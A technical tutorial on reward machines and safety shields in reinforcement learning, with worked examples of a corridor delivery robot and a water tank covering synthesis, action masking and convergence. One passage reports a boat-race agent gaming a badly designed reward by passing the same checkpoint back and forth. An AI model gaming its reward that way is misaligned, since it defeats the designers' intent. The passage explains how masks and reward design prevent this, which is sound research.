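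Two tasks for the simulated running robot show when counterfactual updates help. In one, the robot had to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. By the end of training, it completed 9 laps on average with counterfactual updates and about 6 with the hierarchical method. Without either, it had learned nothing useful even after 30 million steps. The robot often happened to reach one point while heading for the other, and counterfactual updates let it learn from this.

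In the other task, the robot had to pass a series of points in one direction and earned a reward only at the last one. Imagining a different machine state rarely produced a reward in this task. The hierarchical method reached the end in fewer than 90 steps, while counterfactual updates were unreliable and took 120 steps in some runs.

Counterfactual updates reduce the experience an agent needs but require more computation, since every real step requires an update for each machine state in each task. In the crafting game, training on all ten tasks took 1.3 minutes with ordinary Q-learning and 49 minutes with counterfactual updates. In the world of moving balls, it took 3.1 and 23.4 hours. The extra computation may still be worthwhile for a physical robot, because each real step takes time and causes wear.

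### What a finite machine cannot recognise

A reward machine can distinguish histories only by patterns that a finite automaton can recognise, known as regular languages. These include sequences, loops, alternatives and "never", but not counting without an upper limit.

Suppose a larger robot loads any number of parcels, one per step, then unloads them one at a time and earns a reward only for the last. No finite reward machine can give this reward correctly for every number of parcels. Take a machine with n states and the n + 1 histories in which the robot has loaded 0, 1, 2, … or n parcels. At least two of these histories, with i and j parcels (i < j), must leave the machine in the same state. After i unloadings, the machine should give the reward in the first case but not in the second. It can't, because in both cases it has been in the same states and read the same labels since the loading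 ended. If the robot holds at most five parcels, a finite machine is enough, with separate states for the different loads.

RML reward machines, which Donnelly and colleagues introduced in October 2025, remove the limit by storing values. Their state is a formula in the Runtime Monitoring Language (RML), which is used to check event sequences while a system runs. Each event rewrites the formula. If a label contains an order for seven parcels, the formula can store n = 7 and subtract one after each delivery, and the machine gives the reward when n reaches zero. The designer writes this once for all values of n.

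In the researchers' main experiment, the agent read a number from 1 to 10 at A, then had to visit B and C once and D that many times. Agents with an RML reward machine learned the task for every number. Agents with counting reward automata, which are reward machines with added counters, failed for numbers above 3, but only because the researchers had defined no input events for larger numbers. The result therefore shows how much less a designer has to write in RML, not that RML agents learn better. For numbers up to 3, agents using counting automata with counterfactual updates learned faster than those using RML machines, which did not use such updates.

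The extra memory may make the number of possible formulas infinite. The table of estimates would then be infinite too, and the proof that Q-learning converges would no longer apply. Donnelly and colleagues kept the number finite in their experiments. Their prototype also slows each step, because the learning program has to exchange messages with a separate monitor.

### Deadlines in real time and graded rewards

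A finite machine can handle a deadline of 30 steps by using its states to count them, but this becomes awkward when steps vary in length. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) works with rules about measured quantities and elapsed time. In one example, a system must eventually reach the region between positions 3 and 5 and, whenever it leaves after that, return within one time unit.

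Their machine replaces the single state u with a list. Each entry has a clock and a set of weights showing how much of the entry is in each state of an automaton for the rule. A new obligation adds an entry with its clock at zero. The weights also allow for near misses. At position 3.1, just inside the region, the machine counts the system as 60 percent inside and 40 percent outside. Half of the 40 percent stays in the state for "at the target", and the other half starts a new entry that waits for a return. The total weight in good states is now 0.8, and the reward is a tenth of that, 0.08. If an entry's clock passes 1 before the system returns, the waiting weight moves to a failure state and earns no further reward.

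The largest possible return is 1, and Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with an expected return of 1 satisfies the rule with probability 1. The proof does not cover policies with expected returns just below 1. In their worked example, a tenth of the weight misses its deadline, and the system can still earn 90 percent of the full reward at every later step.

The experiments tested the method in five simulated environments, including robot arms and a robotic hand. One task was to visit two regions in order while staying within bounds. Agents with the new machine soon satisfied this rule in every test run and did better than the alternatives in four of the five environments. The harder task also required agents to return to the centre within 30 time steps of each visit. Agents with the new machine still learned optimal or nearly optimal policies, while those that relied on a record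 of past measurements or a recurrent neural network did much worse. Those other agents also trained on a different reward, which scored how strongly the run satisfied the rule, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of the machine's memory from that of its reward.

The list can grow without limit because many clocks may be running at once, but in the experiments it held at most 50 entries. When the list is full, the machine discards any new entry, and the agent loses that share of the reward for the rest of the run even if it meets the deadline.

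*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) also extends finite machines. Its labels give each event a degree between 0 and 1, such as how close the robot is to the desk, and registers store the highest or lowest degree so far. The agent can therefore receive rewards for partial progress. In the paper's experiments, this worked at least as well as all-or-nothing rewards, and better in some environments. However, the reward now depends on the registers as well as u. An agent that observes only s and u can again receive different rewards for what looks like the same step, so in general it would need to observe the registers too.

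### Learning the machine from traces

Designers can write the reward machine as a table or have software translate it from temporal logic. If nobody knows the right machine, a program can search for one that fits recorded runs. The methods below assume that every label in those runs is correct.

The search needs a way to compare machines. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) uses an example with three rooms off a hallway. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear in either the blue or the green room, and the agent sees only the room it is in. It earns a reward of 1 for eating the cookie. Since "ate a cookie" is one of the events, a machine with a single state predicts every reward correctly. But that machine does not record where the cookie might be, so the researchers look for the machine that best predicts the next label.

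For each machine state u and label σ, let N(u, σ) be the set of labels that came next anywhere in the recorded traces. The program minimises

Σ log |N(u_t, σ_t)|

over all steps t of all traces, where u_t and σ_t are the machine's state and the label at that step. The fewer labels can follow, the better the prediction. With a one-state machine, six labels can follow "in the hallway": the hallway again, the orange room, and the blue and green rooms with or without a cookie. Each such step costs log 6, or about 1.79. In a machine with a state for "the cookie is in the green room", only four labels can follow, and the cost falls to log 4, or about 1.39.

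The designer must set a limit, u_max, on the number of states. Without one, the program could give every recorded history its own state, which would predict the recordings perfectly but be no help in a new run. A machine is "perfect" if its state and the current observation predict the next observation and reward as well as the entire history does. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that, as exploration grows without limit, any perfect machine with at most u_max states minimises the sum. They do not prove the converse, that every machine with the lowest sum is perfect.

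The delivery robot shows why the converse can fail. Its labels record whether it is at the pickup, at the desk or in the stairwell, but not whether it has a parcel. Any of the four labels can follow the empty label, whether or not the robot has a parcel, so the two-state machine from the start of this section scores no better than a one-state machine. The program chooses the states first, then sets the rewards by averaging what the agent received, so the one-state machine would give a fraction of a point for every visit to the desk. Adding the event "parcel delivered" to the labels would solve the problem, because keeping track of the pickup would then improve the machine's predictions.

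To shorten the search, the researchers collapse repeated labels in a trace into one and merge traces that begin the same way. Collapsing repetitions saves a great deal of work but removes all information about how long something lasted, so a machine learned from such traces could not enforce the three-second rule for the water tank's valve. Local search, which improves a candidate machine through small changes, worked best of the search methods they tried. In three environments where the agent could see only part of the state, agents that learned a machine and a policy together did significantly better than agents with recurrent neural networks. Counterfactual updates require care in such environments because an experience that is possible in one machine state may be impossible in another. For example, the agent can't find a cookie in the green room when the cookie is in the blue room.

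### Learning the machine from an expert's behaviour

Shehab and colleagues recover a machine from the policy of an optimal expert, without seeing any rewards. If the expert acts differently in the same cell after two different sequences of labels, those sequences must have led to different machine states. In the corridor, an expert in cell 1 would tend to go left after a delivery and right after a pickup, so "carrying" and "empty-handed" cannot be the same state. The program collects all such pairs and passes them to a solver for logical constraints. It looks for a machine with one state that satisfies the constraints, then two states, and so on until it succeeds. A separate calculation finds rewards that would make the expert's behaviour optimal.

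Sequences of up to |S| × u_max² labels are always long enough, where |S| is the number of environment states. For the corridor and a two-state machine, that is 5 × 2² = 20. Much shorter sequences are often enough. In a 16-cell grid where the agent patrols four rooms in order, the bound is 256, but sequences of six labels were enough to recover the true machine, apart from the names of its states. Under the assumption that repeating a label never changes the machine's state, the solver took 0.81 seconds for 7,264 pairs. Without that assumption, it took about 7 seconds for 168,341 pairs.

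In these experiments, the program received the expert's exact action probabilities after every possible label sequence up to the chosen length. Shehab and colleagues leave the question of how many demonstrations would be needed to estimate these probabilities to future work.

The same behaviour can also fit more than one reward machine. In one example, a robot receives a reward of 1 at every step once it has stacked blocks in the right order. If it passes through a forbidden arrangement on the way, it receives 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. In both cases, nothing the robot does later can change its reward, so the expert acts at random from then on, and the program cannot use that later behaviour to distinguish success from failure. When allowed four states, the number in the true machine, the program found more than 1,000 machines that fitted the behaviour. With three states, it found only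 one, apart from copies with the states renamed.

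## The shield: computing which actions are allowed

Like a reward machine, a shield is a finite-state machine that reads labels, but it outputs a set of actions instead of a number. In a slightly simplified version of the definition by Alshiekh and colleagues, it consists of

(Q, q₀, A × Λ, 2^A, δ, λ)

Q is a finite set of states and q₀ is the start state. A is the set of actions, Λ is the set of labels, and 2^A is the set of all subsets of A. The output function λ gives the set of allowed actions, λ(q), in each state q. After the agent chooses an action a and the environment responds with a label l, the shield moves from q to δ(q, a, l). Its transitions must depend on actions as well as labels because a safety rule can restrict the actions themselves, as the water tank's valve rule does.

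A designer could write λ by hand for the corridor robot, but for larger systems, software computes it from the safety rule and the model. This process is called synthesis.

### A game against the environment

Synthesis starts by translating the safety rule into a safety automaton with states z. The model is also an automaton, with states m. If both read the same actions and labels, they form a product whose states are the pairs q = (z, m).

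The software treats this product as a game. In each round, the agent picks an action, an opponent representing the environment responds with a label, and both automata move. The agent wins if the rule holds forever. Alshiekh and colleagues let the environment move first, but this section uses the order in Alechina and Logan's description of the game, which keeps the robot's example simple.

Let W₀ be the set of all pairs in which z is a safe state, together with all pairs in which the environment has departed from the model. The software then deletes every state in which the agent has no safe action:

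W_{i+1} = { q ∈ W_i : for some action a, δ(q, a, l) ∈ W_i for every label l }

Deleting one state can leave another without a safe action, so the software repeats the step until nothing changes. This has to happen eventually, because there are only finitely many states to delete. The remaining set, W, is called the winning region. One more pass gives the allowed actions:

λ(q) = { a : δ(q, a, l) ∈ W for every label l }

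If the start state is not in W, no shield can enforce this rule under this model. The designers then have to relax the rule, give the agent more actions or find a more precise model.

### The robot's shield

The robot's safety automaton has the states "intact" and "fallen". If each label includes the cell number, the model's state is the robot's cell. Whenever the robot moves right from cell 0, 1 or 2, the opponent decides whether the move covers one cell or two.

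If we ignore departures from the model, W₀ contains cells 0 to 3, all with the automaton in the state "intact". "Stay" is safe in each cell, so the software deletes nothing and W equals W₀. The last pass then checks every possible outcome of every action.

| Cell | Where "left" leads | Where "right" can lead | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 or 2 | left, stay, right |
| 1 | 0 | 2 or 3 | left, stay, right |
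| 2 | 1 | 3 or 4 | left, stay |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | left, stay |

The shield blocks "right" in cells 2 and 3, so the robot can reach the desk only by sliding from cell 1 to cell 3. This is why its expected return from cell 2 fell to about 0.33 in the earlier example.

Suppose the robot gets new wheels and never slides. From cell 1 it always moves to cell 2, where the shield blocks the only move that leads to the desk, so it can never deliver a parcel. The robot never breaks the safety rule, and the model is still correct by the earlier definition because it accepts everything the robot does. The designers would notice that no rewards arrive, but the synthesis gives no warning because the rule "never be in cell 4" does not involve the desk. If they removed the slides from the model, the new shield would block "right" only in cell 3.

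### Why the water tank's shield needs memory

In the corridor, the allowed actions depend only on the current cell, but in the water tank they depend on the water level, the valve's position and how long the valve has been in that position. With 50 litres in the tank, for example, the shield must block "close" if the valve has been open for one second but can allow it after three. The shield's state q therefore has to record whether the valve has kept its present setting for one second, two seconds or at least three.

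The tank also shows how deletion looks ahead. Suppose it holds 3 litres, the valve has been open for a long time, and the agent wants to close it. Closing breaks no rule at that moment. But the valve must then stay closed for three seconds, and up to 3 litres may flow out in that time, which would empty the tank. The software finds this by working backwards, here with levels in whole litres:

1. The first pass deletes the state with 1 litre in the tank and a valve that must stay closed for one more second. Opening it breaks the wear rule, and keeping it closed may empty the tank.
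2. The second pass deletes the state with 2 litres and two more seconds to wait, because keeping the valve closed may lead to the state that the first pass deleted.
3. The state with 3 litres and an open valve survives, because the agent can leave the valve open. The shield blocks "close" there, since closing may lead to 2 litres with two seconds to wait.

At 4 litres the agent may close the valve, because at least 1 litre will remain when the agent can next open it. The same calculation for the top of the tank shows that the agent may open the valve only at 93 litres or less.

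Alshiekh and colleagues' game for the tank has 602 states after they merge all the error states into one and all the paradise states into another. Their software computed the shield in less than a second. In their experiment, Q-learning and a similar algorithm, SARSA, both found an optimal policy with or without the shield, but much sooner with it.

### Why the shield is safe and no stricter than necessary

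The rule holds as long as the environment matches the model, because the system never leaves W. It starts in W, and every state in W has at least one allowed action, since the software deletes any state that has none. Every allowed action leads to a state in W, whatever label follows.

This argument does not depend on rewards or the learning algorithm, so the shield protects even an agent that has not learned anything yet. It also follows from the definitions that designers can replace the reward machine without recomputing the shield.

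Könighofer and colleagues (2025) demonstrated shielding on a drone that had to deliver packages while a second drone might try to collide with it. They modelled the second drone as an opponent, so the safety guarantee held whatever that drone did. The shielded agent never broke the safety rule and learned the task much faster than an unshielded agent, which eventually reached a similar reward but only after many violations.

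Alshiekh and colleagues show that the shield is no stricter than necessary. After any action that the shield blocks, the opponent could force a violation within finitely many steps, using only behaviour that the model accepts. The researchers construct an environment in which every outcome the model accepts has a positive probability. In that environment, the blocked action leads to a violation with positive probability, whatever the agent does afterwards. The real environment might be this one, so any shield that is safe in every environment covered by the model has to block the action.

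This result depends on the model. For the robot that never slides, blocking "right" in cell 2 prevents no accidents. Alechina and Logan say in one place that the shield should exclude an action only if it "must" lead to an unsafe state. Their algorithm is stricter and excludes any action after which the environment could force the agent into an unsafe state.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

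- The model accepts everything that the real environment can do.
- The labels are correct, and the shield receives each one before the agent's next choice.
- The system starts in the winning region.
- The environment carries out the action that the shield allowed. If a faulty motor sometimes turns "stay" into "right", the model has to include that outcome.
- The safety rule covers what the designers want to prevent. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep a drone out of states marked "collision" but cannot ensure that its vision system recognises an object.

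### When the environment departs from the model

The standard construction treats every state outside the model as safe, so the shield allows every action once the model has proved wrong. Alechina and Logan call this a "debatable choice".

The convention can be used to solve the game without being applied during the run. For example, after a slide from cell 1 to the desk that the model omits, the shield could take the new cell number from the label, set its model state to cell 3 and continue to block "right". This works only if the label identifies a state in the winning region. Even then, the proof no longer holds, because the model may be wrong again.

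Another approach is to repair the specification during the run, as Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) do in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*. GR(1) is a restricted form of temporal logic in which designers list assumptions about the environment and the guarantees the system must provide while those assumptions hold. In one example, a mine pump must run in the step after high water and stay off in the step after methane appears, because pumping could cause an explosion. The designers assume that high water and methane never occur together. If both occur, no action meets both requirements, and the original shield's behaviour is undefined.

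When a checking program detects such a case, the system pauses the agent. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened, and a synthesis program tests whether a shield still exists. If none does, the learning program weakens the guarantees as well. Engineers can read the new specification to see what changed. In the mine, though, if the new assumptions allow both dangers at once, the learning program has to weaken one of the two requirements, possibly the one that prevents explosions. Georgescu and colleagues report near-optimal rewards and full compliance with the specification in the mine and in a submarine game.

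### The cost of synthesis

Translating a safety formula of length n into an automaton can produce on the order of 2^(2^n) states, which is 256 for n = 3, 65,536 for n = 4 and more than four billion for n = 5. The size of the game is the automaton's size times the model's size, and solving the game takes time proportional to its size. As Alechina and Logan point out, the time needed to compute a shield and the shield's size are therefore both double exponential in the length of the formula.

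Many useful rules are far from this worst case. The valve rule, for example, needs only a few states. Alshiekh and colleagues computed a shield in 2 seconds for a 9-by-9 grid in which the robot had to avoid walls and could not stay on a bomb for more than two steps. The shield for a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent took 0.6 seconds. The model can be a larger obstacle than the rule, since each yes-or-no feature added to it can double its number of states.

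### Writing the conditions by hand

Designers can avoid solving a game by writing a condition for each action themselves. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Pure-Past Action Masking*, give each action a formula about the past, and the agent may take the action only if its formula is true. The operator ⊖, "yesterday", looks back one step. A second operator, "since", expresses that something has been true ever since some earlier event. Their formulas for the water tank are

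φ_open = level ≤ 93 ∧ (closed → ⊖closed ∧ ⊖⊖closed)

φ_close = level ≥ 4 ∧ (open → ⊖open ∧ ⊖⊖open)

The software evaluates these formulas using only the current labels and the truth value of each part of the formula one step earlier, so the work per step doesn't grow with the length of the run. Storing these values multiplies the number of states by a factor at most exponential in the length of the formulas, compared with doubly exponential for a shield. The method also needs no model.

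The tradeoff is that this method does not look ahead automatically. Solving the game would calculate the limits of 4 and 93 litres from the flow rates and the three-second rule. Here the designer has to work them out herself, and if she writes 96 instead of 93, the method has no way to detect the mistake.

The method also does not check that the agent always has an allowed action. Varricchione and colleagues assume that one always exists, but their tank formulas, read literally, violate this assumption. Suppose the valve opens at 93 litres and the level rises to 95 in the first second. Then φ_open is false because the level is above 93, and φ_close is false because the valve has been open for only one second, so the agent has no allowed action. The limit of 93 should apply only while the valve is closed, with a separate limit for a valve that has been open for three seconds or more. Synthesis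 excludes such dead ends by deleting every state without a safe action.

Varricchione and colleagues prove that masks can express any restriction that a shield can, provided the formulas can refer to the state of the shield's model. They do this by translating a finished shield's output function into formulas, so the lookahead still has to be computed first.

In the first experiment, a robot served food and drinks to four guests. It was not allowed to give alcohol to children or serve any guest a second drink or snack. The mask had information about which guests were children and which had already been served, which the robot could not observe. Agents with the mask learned to complete all four serving tasks sooner than agents that received extra rewards for following the rules. The agents with extra rewards committed a median of 164.5 violations.

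The second experiment used a boat race with a badly designed reward. The boat lost 1 point at every step and gained 3 whenever it reached a checkpoint in the clockwise direction, so it could collect rewards by moving back and forth over the same checkpoint. An ordinary Q-learning agent did this and made no net progress around the course. The mask allowed each move only if the boat had last passed a suitable checkpoint, and masked agents learned to complete laps perfectly. The mask supplied much of this solution by ruling out going back over a checkpoint. A reward machine could have removed the incentive to go back and forth by rewarding only the next checkpoint in the sequence.

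Neither experiment compares masks with shields. Varricchione and colleagues also implemented the water tank but left out the results, because their theorem implies that masked and shielded agents learn the same policies there.

### Continuous states and actions

The deletion algorithm requires a finite number of states and actions, but a physical robot can turn by any angle. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) expresses safety rules as formulas over real numbers. The robot in the paper drives through unknown surroundings and uses lidar to measure the distance to obstacles in a fixed set of directions. One formula limits how far the robot may drive forward when an obstacle is in its path. Another forbids right turns when an obstacle is too close.

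Before the robot starts, a program checks that every possible combination of sensor reading and shield memory state has at least one action that satisfies all the formulas. This property is called realizability. During the run, if the agent chooses an unsafe action, the shield replaces it with a safe one, ideally the closest. The collision formulas cover only the next step, which is enough because the modelled robot moves exactly the commanded distance and has no momentum. For a heavy vehicle, the formulas would have to include its braking distance.

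A robot that only has to avoid collisions may move back and forth in front of an obstacle until its time runs out. Kim and colleagues therefore added a rule against loops. The shield stores the robot's recent positions and the actions it took at each one, and it blocks the robot from repeating a stored action at the same position. Two positions or two actions count as the same if they fall into the same cell of a grid.

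If the memory is long and the action grid is coarse, the robot can run out of allowed actions. With 100 entries in memory and the coarsest grid, the shield found no safe action at some point in 336 of 500 test episodes. With the same memory and the finest grid, it always found one in testing, but the realizability check showed that situations without a safe action could still occur.

The complete shield slightly increased how often a well-trained agent reached its target, from 87 to 92 percent of runs, and reduced collisions from 3 percent to zero. An agent without access to the lidar data collided in 78 percent of runs. The collision rules alone reduced this to zero, but only 40 percent of runs reached the target because many former collisions became timeouts. With the loop rule and the closest safe action, the success rate rose to 69 percent, and about 1 percent of runs ended in a collision.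 Kim and colleagues attribute these collisions to the lidar's limited view and expect that more sensors would prevent them. They also describe the time needed to compute a replacement action as an open problem.

### Shields that also require progress

A robot that stays in cell 0 forever obeys the rule "never be in cell 4". Designers need the operator F, "eventually", to require deliveries as well. The formula GF(at the desk) means that the robot reaches the desk again and again. Neither this formula nor the requirement to deliver a parcel eventually is a safety rule.

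GR(1) allows goals of this form, and its synthesis takes polynomial time, compared with doubly exponential time for temporal logic in general. In the corridor, an opponent that controls the slides can prevent every safe delivery by never letting the robot slide, so the robot cannot guarantee the combined goal. If the designers add the assumption GF(slide), the robot can move between cells 1 and 2 until a slide takes it to the desk. Georgescu and colleagues' shield keeps the agent in states from which it can still reach its goals but does not force it to pursue them. The robot may stay in cell 0, so the reward has to give it a reason to leave.

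*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents a post-shield that also enforces progress. It works with ω-regular rules, which are the requirements on infinite traces that finite automata can express, including both safety and progress. During the run, the shield adjusts the probabilities that a trained policy assigns to actions, setting those of unsafe actions to zero. If the agent must eventually stop using an action, the shield makes that action less likely each time the agent takes it. If the agent must keep using an action, the shield makes it more likely each time the agent could take it but doesn't.

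For an action of this last type, the new weight is

μ(a) + γn

where μ(a) is the original probability, n is the number of missed opportunities since the agent last took the action, and γ determines how strongly the shield intervenes. Suppose that at a junction a robot turns towards a charging station with probability 0.1 and the other way with probability 0.9. After four missed opportunities with γ = 0.05, turning towards the station has a weight of 0.3. The two weights add up to 1.2, so the new probability is 0.3/1.2 = 0.25. With γ = 0.5, it would be 2.1/3 = 0.7.

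The shield also sets any probability at or below a threshold θ to zero. With θ = 0.05, the robot has to turn towards the station after at most 340 missed opportunities if γ = 0.05, or 34 if γ = 0.5. Operators can change γ during the run, for instance by raising it when the battery is low.

Minimal interference is harder to define for progress rules, because no finite run proves a violation. Anand and colleagues instead prove that, for any run length and any ε > 0, designers can choose γ and θ so that if a run of that length could still satisfy the rule, shielding lowers its probability by less than ε. Under some further conditions, the shielded policy's reward also stays within ε of the original policy's.

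The researchers tested the shield on 383 random grids in which a robot had to keep returning to a target region. For comparison, they randomly perturbed the same policies so that the robot would reach the region by chance. At similar average rewards, the shielded robots visited it much more often. A higher γ led to more visits but lower rewards, especially if the region was far from where the robot earned its rewards. The researchers did not compare the shield with other shields, because the software for the closest alternatives was unavailable.

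The shield computation can treat random events as an opponent's choices or as random, and in the second case the shield can guarantee progress with probability 1. The second option works in the corridor, because a robot that slides with probability 0.1 will eventually slide from cell 1 to the desk if it keeps trying. The computation doesn't need the probability, only the fact that a slide is possible. But if the model includes slides and the real robot never slides, the guarantee is false, whereas the same kind of error would only make a safety shield too strict. According to Anand and colleagues, a shield built from an approximate model would have to overestimate what the environment can do when checking safety and underestimate it when checking progress, which they leave to future work.

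## One cycle of the loop: allowed actions, transition, event, reward

At every step, the shield, agent, environment and reward machine act in a fixed order. Alshiekh and colleagues define the shield's part of this cycle, and Toro Icarte and colleagues define the reward machine's part. The complete cycle below combines their definitions and appears in neither paper. Unless a source is named, this section's claims about the combined system are derived from those definitions.

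### The cycle as an algorithm

At the start of an episode, the software sets s to the starting state, u to u₀ and q to the shield state that matches s. It then repeats these steps:

1. The shield outputs the allowed actions, λ(q).
2. The agent picks an action a from λ(q), usually the one with the highest estimate Q(s, u, q, a) and occasionally a random one.
3. The environment carries out a and moves to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a).
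4. The labelling function turns s′ into a label, l = L(s′).
5. The reward machine outputs the reward r = δ_r(u, l) and moves to u′ = δ_u(u, l).
6. The shield moves to q′ = δ(q, a, l).
7. The agent updates Q(s, u, q, a), using r and the highest estimate among the actions in λ(q′).
8. The software replaces s, u and q with s′, u′ and q′.

Steps 5 and 6 can run in either order because neither machine uses the other's output. In Alshiekh and colleagues' version, the shield computes the allowed actions from q and the latest label, and adds that label to its state only after the agent has chosen an action. Here, q already includes the latest label, so the allowed actions are the same.

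The software has to reset u and q whenever it resets the environment. Suppose an episode ends in cell 1 and the next one starts in cell 2. If q still records cell 1, the shield allows "right", and the robot has a one-in-ten chance of falling down the stairwell on its first move.

| Part | Input | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | q, the chosen action, the label | must not use rewards or the agent's estimates |
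| Agent | s, u, q, the allowed actions, the reward | must not act outside λ(q) |
| Environment | the action | its movement must not depend on u or q |
| Labelling function | the new state, in some versions also the old state and the action | must not use the agent's estimates |
| Reward machine | u, the label | must not use the agent's estimates |

A shield that took rewards into account might allow "right" in cell 2 because the move yields a high reward on average, but the safety rule forbids trading safety for reward. A pre-shield only lists the allowed actions, so software between the agent and the motors has to enforce the list by rejecting any other action.

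### One step with numbers

Suppose the robot is in cell 1 with a parcel on board. All estimates are 0, the learning rate α is 0.5 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The shield allows all three actions in cell 1, and the agent chooses "right". The robot slides two cells to the desk, and the labelling function outputs a label with "at the desk" and the cell number. The reward machine outputs 1 and moves from "carrying" to "empty-handed". The shield moves to its state for cell 3, where it allows only "left" and "stay". Because q merely repeats the cell number here, the estimates don't need a separate entry for it, and the update is

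Q(1, carrying, right) ← 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × max(0, 0) − 0) = 0.5

The two zeros in the maximum are the estimates for "left" and "stay" at the desk. "Right" does not appear, because the shield blocks it there.

Toro Icarte and colleagues' algorithm has no shield, so its maximum runs over all actions. Under a shield, that can ruin the policy. Designers often start with high estimates to encourage exploration, because the agent then tries each action until experience lowers its estimate. Suppose all estimates start at 1 and the task ends with the first delivery. The shield always blocks "right" in cell 2, so no experience ever lowers Q(2, carrying, right). If the maximum includes it, the other estimates for a robot with a parcel in cell 2 settle at

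Q(2, carrying, stay) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

Q(2, carrying, left) = 0.9 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.82

The robot therefore stays in cell 2, where there is a move it will never be able to make. If the maximum covers only allowed actions, the values are about 0.30 for "stay" and 0.33 for "left", so the robot goes back to cell 1 to try again.

Starting all estimates at 0 avoids the problem in the corridor because no reward there is negative, but it doesn't work in general. If steps have negative rewards, 0 may also be too high, and a neural network can produce high estimates for actions that the agent has never tried.

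### When learning converges

The agent learns in the product of the environment, the reward machine and the shield. The states of this product are the triples (s, u, q), and the actions in each state are those in λ(q). For these actions,

p′((s′, u′, q′) | (s, u, q), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ_u(u, L(s′)) and q′ = δ(q, a, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise

and the reward is δ_r(u, L(s′)). As before, all the randomness comes from the environment, so the product is an ordinary MDP in which some states have fewer actions than others.

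Alshiekh and colleagues argue in the same way that any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges on the product of environment and shield. Adding a reward machine doesn't change the argument. For Q-learning to converge, the agent must keep trying every allowed action in every state, and the learning rate must fall gradually. With a constant rate of 0.5, the estimates never settle. In the example above, a second attempt from cell 1 that ends in cell 2 would cut the estimate from 0.5 to 0.25, and another slide to the desk would raise it again.

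The agent converges to the best policy that the shield permits, which may yield less reward than the best policy without a shield.

The shield also has to stay the same, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out, because otherwise the agent is learning in an MDP that keeps changing. This affects shields that learn their model during training. For example, *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* updates its shield as new data come in, so the convergence argument applies only once the shield has stopped changing.

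### When the agent cannot see q

Alshiekh and colleagues assume that the agent receives q, but they say it doesn't need q if the safety rule is a condition on the current label alone and that label determines the state of the shield's model. The corridor meets both conditions, since the cell number determines the allowed actions.

The water tank does not, because its allowed actions also depend on how long the valve has kept its setting. An agent that sees only the water level and the valve's position has a single estimate for "keep the valve open", whether the valve opened one second ago or three. This estimate is an average that shifts whenever the agent's policy changes how often each situation occurs. The proof of convergence no longer holds, and the best policy may need a distinction the agent can't make.

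Showing the agent the list of allowed actions helps, but it may not be enough. *VAM* (2026), which applies action masks to language models that play chess, makes the current mask part of the state. In the tank, the list contains only "open" both one second and two seconds after the valve opens, so the agent would not know from the list whether it must wait one more second or two more before it can close the valve.

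Learning can succeed without q even where the proof doesn't apply. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a neural network to drive a simulated car around a block, giving it only the car's position and heading. With a shield, the network learned faster and the car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. They also trained a network to play the video game Seaquest with only the screen as input. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and kept it from surfacing too early without any rescued divers. The shielded agent never broke these rules and scored about as well as the unshielded one.

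### Counterfactual updates under a shield

Counterfactual updates train the agent on what the same action would have earned in every other state u of the reward machine. They remain valid under a shield if the allowed actions do not depend on u. The agent could then have chosen the same action in any other machine state, because λ(q) is the same, and the shield would have moved to the same q′. The counterfactual step therefore occurs in the product with the right probability, and Toro Icarte and colleagues' proof of convergence still applies.

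The software can treat q in the same way. If the tank's valve has been open for three seconds and the agent keeps it open for another, the software can work out what would have happened if the valve had been open for only one. It must leave out imagined steps in which the shield would have blocked the action. For example, the shield allows "close" after three seconds but not after one.

### Safety rules that depend on the stage of the task

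Some safety rules apply only during part of a task. Suppose the building's managers want to keep the robot away from the stairwell unless it has a reason to be there. They add a rule that a move may end at the desk only if the robot was carrying a parcel before the move. The allowed actions then depend on the parcel as well as the cell:

| Cell | Empty-handed | Carrying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | left, stay, right | left, stay, right |
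| 1 | left, stay | left, stay, right |
| 2 | left, stay | left, stay |
| 3 | left | cannot occur |

In cell 1, an empty-handed robot may no longer move right, because it could slide to the desk. After a delivery, it must leave the desk at once. Synthesis has to account for this change of stage. If a locked door kept the robot at the desk after a delivery, the shield would have to block the delivery.

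The designers can let the shield read u or give its safety automaton separate states for "carrying" and "empty-handed". Reading u saves a little memory, but a mistake in the reward machine can then also make the robot unsafe, and the designers have to recompute the shield whenever a change to the rewards alters the machine's states. Separate states avoid both problems because they keep the shield independent of the reward machine.

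Either way, counterfactual updates must exclude actions the shield would have blocked. For example, if the robot slides from cell 1 to the desk while carrying a parcel, the software must not use that step to update its estimate for moving right from cell 1 empty-handed. If the maximum includes only allowed actions, this mistake only wastes computation, because the agent never uses that estimate.

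If the shield keeps its own record of the parcel, changing only u produces a state that can never occur, in which the reward machine is "empty-handed" and the shield is "carrying". Updates for such states are harmless but don't help the agent. To produce useful updates, the software has to change both records together. For instance, after a real move from cell 1 to cell 0 with a parcel, it can generate the same move with both machines in "empty-handed", which teaches the agent the way to the pickup.

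### Which action gets the credit

The cycle above uses a pre-shield. With a post-shield, the agent proposes an action that the shield may replace. The shield must then use the executed action to update q. If labels depend on actions, the labelling function must also use the executed action.

The agent now has two actions to learn from, the one it proposed and the one the environment carried out. Suppose the robot is in cell 2 with a parcel and proposes "right", and the shield replaces this with "left". The robot reaches cell 1 and earns a reward of 0. All estimates are still 0 except Q(1, carrying, right), which is 0.5 after the slide in the earlier example. The update for an action that receives credit is 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.225. If a penalty of −1 replaces the reward, the update is 0.5 × (−1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = −0.275.

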